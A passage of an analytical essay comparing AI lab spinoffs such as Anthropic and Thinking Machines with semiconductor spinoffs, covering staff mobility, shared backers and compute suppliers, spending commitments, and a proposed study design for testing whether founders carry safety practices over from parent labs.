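Chip engineers, like AI researchers, often changed employers after a spinoff was founded. Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso (2015), in *Spinoffs and the mobility of U.S. merchant semiconductor inventors*, used patents to follow inventors between firms and concluded that spinoffs were a major reason for Silicon Valley's high mobility. Most of the extra moves were from established firms to recent entrants, much like the moves from DeepMind to Anthropic.

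In both industries, a spinoff can keep absorbing its parent's habits through the employees it hires from the parent, not just through its founders. Thinking Machines, for example, had recruited about 20 people from OpenAI before it announced its existence. DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait six to twelve months before they join a rival. During that time their technical knowledge can go out of date, but their working habits probably change less.

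Because so many people have moved between labs, a similarity between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is almost useless as evidence that Anthropic inherited it. Records from Anthropic's first two years would be far more useful, because the founders made up a much larger share of the staff then and fewer people had arrived from other labs.

### The same investors and suppliers

Fairchild Semiconductor also depended on outside money, and its owner's reluctance to grant stock options was one reason Sporck left for National. In AI, by contrast, a few large companies finance or supply several competing labs at once. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI's February funding round and Nvidia invested $30 billion, and both also supply OpenAI with computing power. The State of AI, a website, names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's two largest backers. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which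 owns its rival xAI, and PitchBook (2026) notes that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

Sharing backers could make two labs more alike, regardless of what their founders had learned. Anthropic has limited its partners' formal power by giving most of them non-voting shares. But a supplier that can withdraw computing power can influence a lab even without a vote.

Anthropic's spending commitments may also limit how cautious it can be. By the time it listed on the stock market in November, it had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. That is about twenty years of revenue at the rate of the first nine months of 2026. Revenue is growing fast, which lightens the burden, but a long pause would still be very hard to afford. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A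 month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, though only by weeks.

### A study that could test inheritance

A better study would have to separate what founders believed before they joined a lab from what they learned there. Its sample should include every AI company founded by former employees of the main labs since about 2015, including those that failed. Most of them don't build frontier models, so researchers would compare practices that almost any AI company needs:

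- who can stop a release
- which tests come before it
- what happens when an employee objects
- whether anyone investigates near misses

They would question several employees at each company, check the answers against records of actual decisions, and repeat the exercise three years later to see what had lasted.

To establish founders' earlier views, researchers would collect what each had written or said about AI's dangers before joining the parent, such as theses, forum posts and job applications. Two people who did not know which company the writer later founded would separately score each text on a scale from dismissing the danger to treating it as a reason to change careers. Founders with no such record would need their own category. The Stanford team classified unclear answers as signs of the engineering blueprint, and doing something similar here would mean counting silence as a lack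 of concern.

Each company would need a match founded in the same year, with a similar product, similar funding and the same main backers where possible. The match's founders should have held similar earlier views but worked at a different lab or a university.

A second comparison could use changes within one parent. OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework until December 2023, so nobody who joined before then could have chosen the company because of it. Of those people, the ones who left in 2025 had worked under the framework and the ones who left in 2021 had not. Comparing founders who left other employers in the same two years would show how much the whole industry had changed.

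If researchers counted both copying the parent and doing the opposite as signs of its influence, almost any result would support inheritance. So they would have to record what each founder objected to, from resignation letters or exit interviews, before looking at the new company. They could then predict that the company would do the opposite on those points and copy its parent on everything else.

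The survey by Feldman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many companies the study would need. If their similarity scores follow a bell curve, start-ups were closer to their parents than to other organizations by about half a standard deviation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, the study would need roughly 60 companies in each group. Keenable's list has only 51 well-funded companies, and fewer than half of the firms the Stanford team approached took part, so the sample would have to include many smaller companies.

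With a sample of that size, two results would count against inheritance. If founders with similar earlier views ran similarly careful companies wherever they had worked, that would point to selection. If the new companies were more like their parents today than like their parents when the founders left, that would point to diffusion.
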